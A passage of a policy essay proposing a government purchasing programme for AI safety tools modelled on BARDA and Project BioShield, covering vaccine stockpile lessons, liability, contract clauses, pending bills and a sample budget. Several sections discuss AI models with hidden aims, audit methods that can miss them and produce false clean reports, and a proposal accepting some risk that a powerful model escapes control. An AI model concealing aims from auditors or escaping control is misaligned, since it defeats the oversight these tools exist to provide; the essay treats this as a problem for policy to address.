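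The government owned more vaccine but could not use it quickly. Reason's *The Feds Monkey Around With Monkeypox* reports that more than a million doses were in Denmark. Officials had to rush to get the manufacturer's facility cleared before they could import the doses. The government also owned bulk vaccine that still had to be put into vials. The health department was slow to ask Bavarian Nordic to do this, and by the time it did, the company had taken on other customers and could not do the work for months, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine* (2022).

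Local officials had to ration the vaccine. New York City at first offered it only to people with a known high-risk exposure (*Critical Elements of an Mpox Vaccination Model*). In August the FDA authorised a new injection method that needed only a fifth of the usual dose (Owens, Currie and colleagues, 2023, *JYNNEOS Vaccination Coverage Among Persons at Risk for Mpox*). By October the federal health department had allocated 1.1 million vials from the stockpile (Kriss, Boersma and colleagues, 2022, *Receipt of First and Second Doses of JYNNEOS Vaccine*). The country had recorded about 30,000 cases by the end of January 2023.

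According to *Monkeypox Virus Infections After 2 Preexposure Doses of JYNNEOS Vaccine*, two doses prevent many cases and make others less severe, but only about a quarter of the people at risk are fully vaccinated. The early shortage can't fully explain this low rate, because supplies later improved.

HHS puts its total spending on Jynneos at $1.94 billion over two decades. Without that money the United States might have had no suitable vaccine to order in 2022, so the original purchase was a success, but the government failed to keep a modest amount ready to use. It has since placed a $143.6 million order that will pay for turning bulk vaccine into the freeze-dried version.

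### Judging products that few people have needed

According to ASPR, officials have used two vaccines and six treatments from BioShield in recent responses to mpox, Ebola and botulism. These eight are about a fifth of the products BioShield has supported. The count does not show how many patients they helped, and the government bought most of the other products for attacks that have never happened.

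An unused anthrax drug can still be worth buying, just as fire insurance can be worth having even if the house never burns down. But it's hard to tell whether the country has bought too much insurance or too little. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) concludes that the effectiveness of the newer smallpox vaccines against smallpox "will remain unknown", because nobody can test them on people with the disease. Success against mpox is encouraging because the viruses are related, but it is indirect evidence.

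Mpox also shows that a product can have benefits its buyers did not plan for. The National Academies note that the developers of Jynneos originally had only smallpox in mind. This counts in BioShield's favour, but it is a weak reason to buy any particular product, because a seller can always suggest that its product might have unexpected benefits.

An AI programme would learn some things faster. Example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running, would operate every day, so officials would soon know how often it broke down, slowed the chips or raised a false alarm. But they would not know how many companies it had deterred from cheating. A method for finding hidden aims could also run for years without finding any, either because there were none or because it had missed them.

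### Legal protection for makers and users

A company may hesitate to supply a countermeasure if it expects patients to sue. Many of these products have had limited testing in people, and millions might take one in an emergency, so even a rare side effect could lead to thousands of claims.

Congress responded with the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It lets the Health Secretary issue a declaration covering particular countermeasures during an emergency or when there is a credible risk of one. The declaration generally protects manufacturers, distributors, the officials who plan a countermeasure's use and the health workers who give it to patients from being sued over injuries from the product, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries can instead apply to a government compensation programme, usually within a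 year of receiving the product. The law makes companies more willing to take part, but it leaves injured people with fewer rights than they would have in court.

AI safety tools would lead to different claims. A data centre operator might sue because example A had damaged its chips or wrongly reported a forbidden job. If an auditor used example B, the method for detecting hidden aims in a model, and missed one, people harmed by the model might sue the auditor. A small firm could not survive many such cases. One could reasonably argue for limiting its liability if it had disclosed the tool's known error rates and followed the agreed procedure.

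It would be a mistake to protect the tool's users from lawsuits too, as the PREP Act does. Unlike a nurse giving a smallpox vaccine, an AI company that runs example B on its own model created the thing it is guarding against. If a clean audit protected the company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to keep looking for problems and more reason to choose the easiest audit to pass.

### Software that goes out of date

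Copying software costs almost nothing. Once example B worked, every AI company could have it the same day, and the government would not need a warehouse to store copies.

But software can go out of date faster than a vaccine. Jynneos had a three-year shelf life, while example B might stop working within months if companies changed how they trained their models. In *AuditBench*, how well the best tool worked depended heavily on how a model had been trained, so a company could disable such a tool by accident. The failure might go unnoticed, because a broken tool can produce the same clean report that a working tool would produce for a model with no hidden aims.

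A year of upkeep could cost as much as development. Suppose it took $2 million to retest and repair example B for each new model, and five leading companies each released two models a year. Upkeep would cost $20 million a year, the same as the hypothetical cost of developing the method in the earlier example. Example A would need upkeep too, because devices break and each new generation of chips might need a new design.

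The other large difference is who uses the product. When the government releases an anthrax drug, doctors and patients want it. Example A would have to run in data centres that AI companies own or rent, and example B on their models. Some of these companies may prefer not to use either.

### Licences and paid maintenance

The government could start by buying a public licence that lets anyone use, study and modify a tool for free. With the tool in example B, this would help small auditing firms and let outside researchers look for flaws. It would also show AI companies how the method worked, and their models might learn about it from public text. A sensible compromise would be to publish the basic software but keep secret the test cases and any technique that would stop working once it was known.

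For example A, the government could license the design to every chipmaker on the same terms, which would support the common standard that IFP wants. The licence should include the design files and the right to hire another company to update them. In 2022 the government owned plenty of bulk vaccine but had to wait for one busy manufacturer to put it into vials. It could face a similar delay with a device that only its original maker could repair.

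A licence does not keep a tool working, so the government would also have to pay for maintenance. The Neupogen and Leukine contracts are a useful model because the government buys access to fresh stock through them. It could likewise pay a yearly fee for access to a working version of a software tool, but only if the tool passed a new test within, say, 60 days of each major model release. A developer that already sold the tool to AI companies would have to update it anyway, so it could accept a lower fee.

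The programme should include several years of maintenance in its first cost estimate for a tool. Otherwise it would repeat the stockpile's problem, in which one budget pays for a product and the money to keep it has to come from another. It should also stop maintaining tools that are no longer useful, even if their developers object.

Before an incident, auditors would need security clearances and signed agreements for access to models, besides the tool itself. If they began negotiating afterwards, they could lose weeks, as health officials did while waiting to bring vaccine from Denmark.

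### Safety conditions in government AI contracts

Free and well-maintained tools might still go unused. The government could encourage companies to use them by making safety measures a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.

The government has begun to set similar conditions. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued a standard clause for contracts to buy large language models and products built on them. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the clause lets the government test a model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. A contractor must notify the government within seven days of a change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors have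 72 hours to report a material violation and must pass many of the requirements on to subcontractors that work on the model.

The clause does not require anything like example A or B, but it could make maintenance easier. If the contracting officer passed on a seven-day notice that a model's safeguards had changed, the testers would have a good reason to retest the tools that monitor that model.

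Federal buying rules have changed whole markets before. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use. Other customers began asking for the same proof of accessibility, and suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two versions. Tillipman also explains that an agency can introduce a condition gradually, for example by first giving higher scores to bids from suppliers that meet it and later rejecting suppliers that do not. An agency could do this with example B by favouring companies that let independent auditors use it on their models.

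Requirements don't always grow, however. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the White House budget office narrowed, delayed and finally withdrew a rule that made suppliers vouch for the security of their software. The foundation warned that an early draft of the GSA clause would reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. GSA has since revised the clause, but the warning would apply to any condition that forced companies to maintain a separate model for the government.

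Tillipman mainly objects that contracts are a poor way to govern AI, because officials negotiate them supplier by supplier and outsiders see only fragments. A 2026 executive order invites AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order calls this voluntary, but agencies could favour companies that agree, or refuse to buy from those that don't. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the arrangement covers, and the order gives companies no right to challenge the decision. Tillipman accepts secrecy for the test questions but not for the standard.

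The government can also use its power as a customer for purposes other than safety. After a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, it labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, though a court has temporarily blocked both measures. The GSA clause lets officials test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version of the clause left less room for political pressure than earlier drafts, but still left some.

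These are good reasons to keep safety conditions narrow and public. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standards, with classified details in a confidential annex, and approve independent assessors. A contract could then require a supplier to meet a published standard using any tool that had passed an independent test, and give the supplier a way to appeal. This would also stop officials from using the condition to favour one toolmaker.

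Contract conditions would reach example A mainly through the data centres that do government work, and example B through the models that agencies buy. The GSA clause generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. A company's newest unreleased model could therefore have a hidden aim that nobody had looked for, write much of the company's own code, and never come under a federal contract. To cover that model, Congress would have to pass a law that applied whether or not the company sold to the government.

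## What an AI safety programme on this model would look like, and the case against it

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an AI safety programme modelled on BARDA or Project BioShield. Several proposals contain useful parts of one, but those with the most ambitious names would mostly do something else.

### The nearest proposals

Kraprayoon's memo comes closest, because it would have the government promise to buy some tools before they exist. It doesn't mention BARDA or set a price, quantity or budget for the promise. For initial funding, it suggests that agencies could use their existing powers to move 5–10% of their AI research funds into security and reliability work. That might pay for a good number of grants, but it would be a poor basis for a purchase guarantee, because a company would have to trust several agencies to keep setting the money aside for years.

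In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes spending $155–275 million to set up CAISI+, an enlarged version of CAISI, and recruiting 80–150 technical staff. Much of the proposal concerns a computer cluster secure enough to withstand attacks by a hostile government. The cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's. CAISI+ would need it to safely hold a copy of a leading model, which many of the most useful tests require. The memo does not propose that CAISI+ order any finished tools, but a programme that did so would need the same kind of facility to test whether they worked.

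The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes a much more ambitious programme, which would compel the leading AI companies to cooperate on safety research under officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The riskiest training would happen in government data centres disconnected from outside networks, where outside scientists could also study large models. The government would also train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, to discover dangers early.

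The essay estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost at most $200 million, and that several billion dollars would let the government see years ahead. Companies have since built far larger computer clusters, so the same lead would now cost much more. Most of the project's money would also go to models and data centres. It could fund safety research through competitions or temporary organisations set up to solve one problem, but it includes no promise to buy the results.

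*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner op-ed by the economist Sebastien Laye, argues that the government should help companies build an AI system that could do ten years of machine learning research in one. The government would set the tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies. Only the security measures resemble an AI safety programme. Unlike the original Warp Speed, which paid for Covid vaccines to protect people from a virus, Laye's plan would speed up the technology that safety tools are supposed to protect people from.

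The best list of things to fund is *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals from the Institute for Progress (IFP). They include building verification hardware, finding hidden behaviour in AI models, protecting against hostile governments, repairing widely used software and detecting new diseases. Since January 2026, IFP has also invited new proposals, which it helps turn into project plans and introduces to philanthropic funders. This could ease the shortage of grantmakers, but a team that built a successful prototype would still have to find a customer.

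In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running, could be one of those tools. The bill that Whitesides co-leads in response would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can improve themselves. This would help officials decide when they needed the tools, but somebody would still have to develop them.

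### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI models had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, still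 an outline in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act present them as bills to regulate AI companies. The FRONTIER Act's summary and the SAFE AI Act's announcement mention no fund for developing safety tools and no power to buy them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could add a fund.

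On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent CAISI would be a more credible tester of safety tools, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

### One possible design

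The programme below combines parts of these proposals with BioShield's contracts. Its budget figures are invented to show how the parts would fit together.

A new purchasing office in the Commerce Department would run the programme. CAISI, in the same department but under a different official, would test the tools. The Energy Department would be a reasonable alternative, since it already runs secure laboratories and large computers, but Commerce has the advantage of housing CAISI, and all three bills would put the regulator there too. But Commerce also promotes American exports, so it might be reluctant to buy a tool that embarrassed an American AI company. CAISI should therefore publish its test results without needing the purchasing office's permission.

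The Homeland Security Secretary would make the threat findings. Two would be enough at first. One would cover thieves or a foreign state using a stolen model to cause mass harm, and the other would cover a model causing such harm while pursuing an aim its developer had not detected. A finding about an international agreement could wait until governments were seriously negotiating one.

A threat finding could take its threshold for how serious an incident must be from U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text introduced in July defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. For a threat finding, only harm to people outside the AI company should count. Otherwise the theft of a valuable model might qualify because of the owner's loss.

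The programme would have $1.5 billion, available for five years.

| What the programme pays for | How it pays | First year, $ million | Five years, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and trials | Development contracts in stages | 70 | 600 |
| Finished devices and other tools | Fixed price on acceptance, with some milestone payments | 0 | 300 |
| Audits of AI models | Price per audit | 20 | 100 |
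| Upkeep of tools in use | Yearly fee, subject to new tests | 0 | 100 |
| Research outside the threat findings | Prizes and small grants | 20 | 100 |
| Secure test site and independent tests | Transfer to CAISI | 60 | 200 |
| Staff | Salaries and overheads | 10 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **180** | **1,500** |

The programme would average $300 million a year, which is about a seventh of what Congress gives BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together, but thirty times CAISI's last reported budget. It is less than a third of what one foundation, Coefficient Giving, was on track to commit in 2026. A fund of this size could not dominate AI safety research and would have to do something that philanthropy does not.

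In the first year, the only finished product the government would buy is audits. Two firms would each examine ten models, at $1 million an audit, using the best methods available. That would roughly cover two new models from each of the five leading developers, if the developers gave the firms access. If some refused, the firms could begin with models that anyone can download.

Most of the $70 million for development would go to example A. Two teams with different designs would get $20 million each for two years' work, in line with IFP's estimate of $30 million over three years. Another $15 million would go to teams working on example B, the method that shows whether a model has hidden aims. The last $15 million would support better protection against theft and automated repair of widely used software. Software repair is a good early project because it reduces the damage an AI hacker can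 do without any AI company's cooperation.

The $300 million for finished tools would stay in reserve until a prototype had survived serious attacks. In the earlier example, a company needed an order worth about $176 million more than its manufacturing costs to justify finishing the device. If a development contract paid half the cost of finishing it, that margin would fall to about $88 million. The reserve could then cover the margin for two suppliers and leave about $124 million for manufacturing. If neither device passed its acceptance test, most of the reserve would remain unspent.

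### Making the AI companies pay instead

The obvious alternative is to require AI companies to develop the tools, or pay others to do so, as a condition of selling advanced models. These companies create the risk and can afford to fund the tools. If five of them split the $300 million a year equally, each would pay $60 million, a small sum for a company worth close to $1 trillion.

A requirement would also create customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he hopes the FRONTIER Act will lead to "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Once every large developer needs an audit, an auditing firm can borrow or raise investment against expected sales, much as a drug company can with a BioShield contract. The government does not have to guess the price or the quantity. Regulation is clearly better than a government purchase for a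 tool that already works but companies prefer not to use.

The most important tools don't work yet. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favours licensing private verifiers, accepts that researchers still cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It argues that verifiers would build the necessary science quickly if the law created demand for it. They might, but they might also sell whatever satisfied the regulator. A verifier with a cheap, weak method could undercut one that spent $20 million developing a better one, unless the regulator could tell the two apart. Khan similarly argues that OpenAI's proposed mandatory evaluations would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with each new model.

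Penalties also have to be large enough. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Paying that once or twice would be cheaper for a company than developing example B. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was stronger because it let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. No company could treat a suspension as an ordinary business cost. But officials would be understandably reluctant to stop a major product because its developer had failed to use a method that nobody had shown to work.

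It would therefore be better to combine public funding with regulation. The government would pay to develop and test a tool, then require companies to use it if it passed. Congress could recover the cost through a fee on the largest developers, so that taxpayers did not permanently subsidise them. The fee should go to the Treasury, or into a fund whose spending the companies could not influence. If companies could withhold the fee whenever they disliked a tool, the programme would have the same weakness as auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit.

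In example A, an American rule could put devices in American data centres but not in those of other countries. Other governments would have to agree to install them, and would reasonably want to inspect the design first. A publicly owned design would be easier to inspect than one belonging to an AI company or its supplier.

### Funding only early research

A cheaper alternative would be to fund research and prototypes but promise no purchases. Examples A and B are both at an early stage, and a large part of the proposed budget could go unspent for years. Kraprayoon notes that more than 10% of the projects in an earlier National Science Foundation programme of fast grants were linked to transformative results. Officials could make many small grants, see what worked, and ask Congress for purchase money later.

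This is nearly the right answer for example B, which is too uncertain to price. The programme above promises development money and audits, but does not promise to buy a finished method. The audits are the main difference from a research-only programme. They put methods to regular use on real models, which researchers might not otherwise be able to do, and reveal practical problems that a paper about specially trained models might miss.

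Research funding alone works less well for example A, because a team with a good prototype would still have no customer. Its engineers would look for other jobs while Congress debated whether to create a purchase fund. Reserving the purchase money at the start would avoid some of that delay and cost little if the prototype failed, because officials would not have signed an order.

The reserve would carry the same risks as BioShield's original fund. Congress could redirect the money, and officials could buy an inferior device to meet a deadline. If Congress did not trust the agency to leave money unspent, funding only the research would be wiser.

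### Would public money replace company spending?

The programme could pay for work that AI companies would have done anyway. Suppose they would have paid for 40% of the $600 million of development. The public would then get only $360 million of additional work, and the companies would save $240 million.

Cost sharing would reduce the loss, as would focusing on tools for outsiders, which companies have less reason to fund. But officials would often have to guess what a company would have done without the contract.

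The supply of people who can do the work is also limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's 2023 essay warned that a government project might crowd out or duplicate the work of independent safety groups, and recommended giving those groups a large say in its priorities. If the programme hired thirty researchers away from nonprofits to work on example B, it might spend a great deal without adding one researcher to the field. Philanthropic funding has grown so fast since 2023 that the problem may now be worse.

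A long contract could eventually attract new people, and example A needs chip and network engineers, most of whom do not work on AI safety now. This objection is therefore a good reason to keep spending on example B modest at first, but a weaker reason to avoid example A. It would also be sensible for the programme to publish how many of its contractors' staff came from other safety projects, since a budget total would not show this.

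### Would safety tools speed up AI?

A tool that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful, which may lead companies to build and sell AI faster. Supporters often present this as an advantage. Kraprayoon's memo argues that security research will encourage people to adopt American AI, and IFP's proposal for example A promises faster adoption in its title. A method for finding hidden aims in models might also teach developers how those models work, which could help them train more capable ones.

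Large national projects carry a further risk. The 2023 Manhattan Project essay explicitly says the government should build very powerful models, including some it has reason to think are dangerous, and accepts some risk that one will escape control. It argues that a secure laboratory is the best place to discover such a danger. That may be true, but a programme that began with this aim could come to prioritise having the most powerful model over testing it. Pressure to compete with China would add to this risk.

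A purchasing programme can avoid the worst of this by refusing to train new frontier models. Its contractors would use existing models and alter them only as much as a test required. Officials could also reject projects whose main result would be a more capable model, even if the applicant described it as safer.

The less obvious effects are hard to prevent. If a company delays a model because it might have hidden aims, and example B then finds none, the company will release it sooner. That is good if example B is reliable, but otherwise the programme will have removed a useful delay. The programme would probably add little to general progress, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models, but false reassurance from a bad test could matter much more.

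### Could the government hire the experts?

The federal government pays technical staff far less than the AI industry does. Most federal technical staff cannot earn more than $195,200 a year, and a higher scale for a small number of posts stops at $250,600 (Mahmood, 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). The median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and the hiring process is slow.

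A programme that buys tools needs fewer specialists than one that invents them, but it still needs some. VaxGen's contract shows how badly officials can misjudge a project's chance of success. The people who decide whether a hardware project passes its next gate have to understand it well enough to disagree with the company.

Money is not the main obstacle. Paying 20 specialists $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 3% of the programme's average spending, and half of the staff budget in the table would cover it. Congress would have to permit the salaries. One model is the hiring authority Mahmood suggests, which would let each agency recruit up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and selection rules. It is based on an authority the Pentagon already has.

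Some evidence suggests that people would apply. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Expressing interest takes little effort, so this does not show that leading AI researchers would accept the job. BARDA's innovation division, however, recruited experienced people from industry for limited terms.

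Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. They could advise on chip design or help repair vulnerable software, but they should not judge a tool that will check their own employer or a competitor. For the same reason, the programme should not recruit testers by relaxing the rule about selling shares. Because there are only about five leading developers, many of the best-qualified people may have a conflict of interest, which a higher salary would not remove.

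### An appearance of safety

A government purchase can make a tool look better than it is. An AI company could truthfully announce that its model had passed an audit in which a federal contractor used a method the government had paid for. Customers would take this to mean that the model was safe, even if the method had missed a third of the hidden aims in its last test.

Officials would be similarly tempted to tell Congress that they had bought six tools and completed 100 audits, because this sounds like progress and is much easier to count than prevented harm. ASPR reports numbers of approvals and stockpiled products for the same reason, though an FDA approval at least has a fairly clear meaning.

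The programme could require anyone who advertised an audit to publish the method's error rates, the models CAISI had tested it on, and the date of the test. It could also refuse to issue a general certificate of safety. Its reports to Congress could start with the number of planted aims the best method had missed that year. An embarrassingly high number would be especially useful, because it would show lawmakers that they had not yet bought a reliable method.

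These rules would help careful readers more than the general public, and a company in a hurry may also choose to believe the reassuring version. The danger is greatest if a regulator accepts a weak audit as a substitute for other precautions, such as restricting what a new model can do. Until an audit method has a good record on fresh tests, the law should require more evidence than a clean result before a model can be released.

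### Too slow for AI

Congress can draft bills quickly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Passing a law takes longer, and carrying it out takes longer still. The Federation of American Scientists thought CAISI+ would need more than 18 months to reach full capacity.

Suppose Congress created the programme in mid-2027 and it signed its first development contracts at the start of 2028. On IFP's three-year schedule, example A would have a mature prototype at the start of 2031. If finishing the device took another four years, as assumed in the earlier example, the first one would pass its acceptance test in 2035. AI could change greatly in that time. A verification device might still be useful in 2035, but it could not be relied on to deal with the models of 2028.

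Better procurement would shorten the wait a little. According to Mahmood, the Pentagon divides its money into research, procurement and maintenance, but software needs all three at once, and this delays or even cancels purchases. Since 2019, a pilot scheme has allowed the Pentagon to pay for some software from a single budget. An AI safety fund could do the same, so a team would not have to wait for a new appropriation when its prototype became a product. Flexible "other transaction" agreements would also help small firms that have never worked for the government.

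Starting before Congress acts would shorten the schedule more. Agencies could fund the first prototypes now from existing research budgets, as Kraprayoon suggests, and philanthropists could pay for others. If two designs for example A began in early 2027, the new programme could take them over when they were half finished and bring the whole schedule forward by a year. Taps outside the chips, like those that Cankaya and colleagues propose, might save more time because no chipmaker would have to redesign its product first.

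Software can be developed much faster. AI systems can write and test much of it, and the first audits could begin within months of the programme opening. Even so, a purchasing programme would be too slow to be the main protection against a danger that appeared next year. The government would need powers over existing AI companies and models for that.
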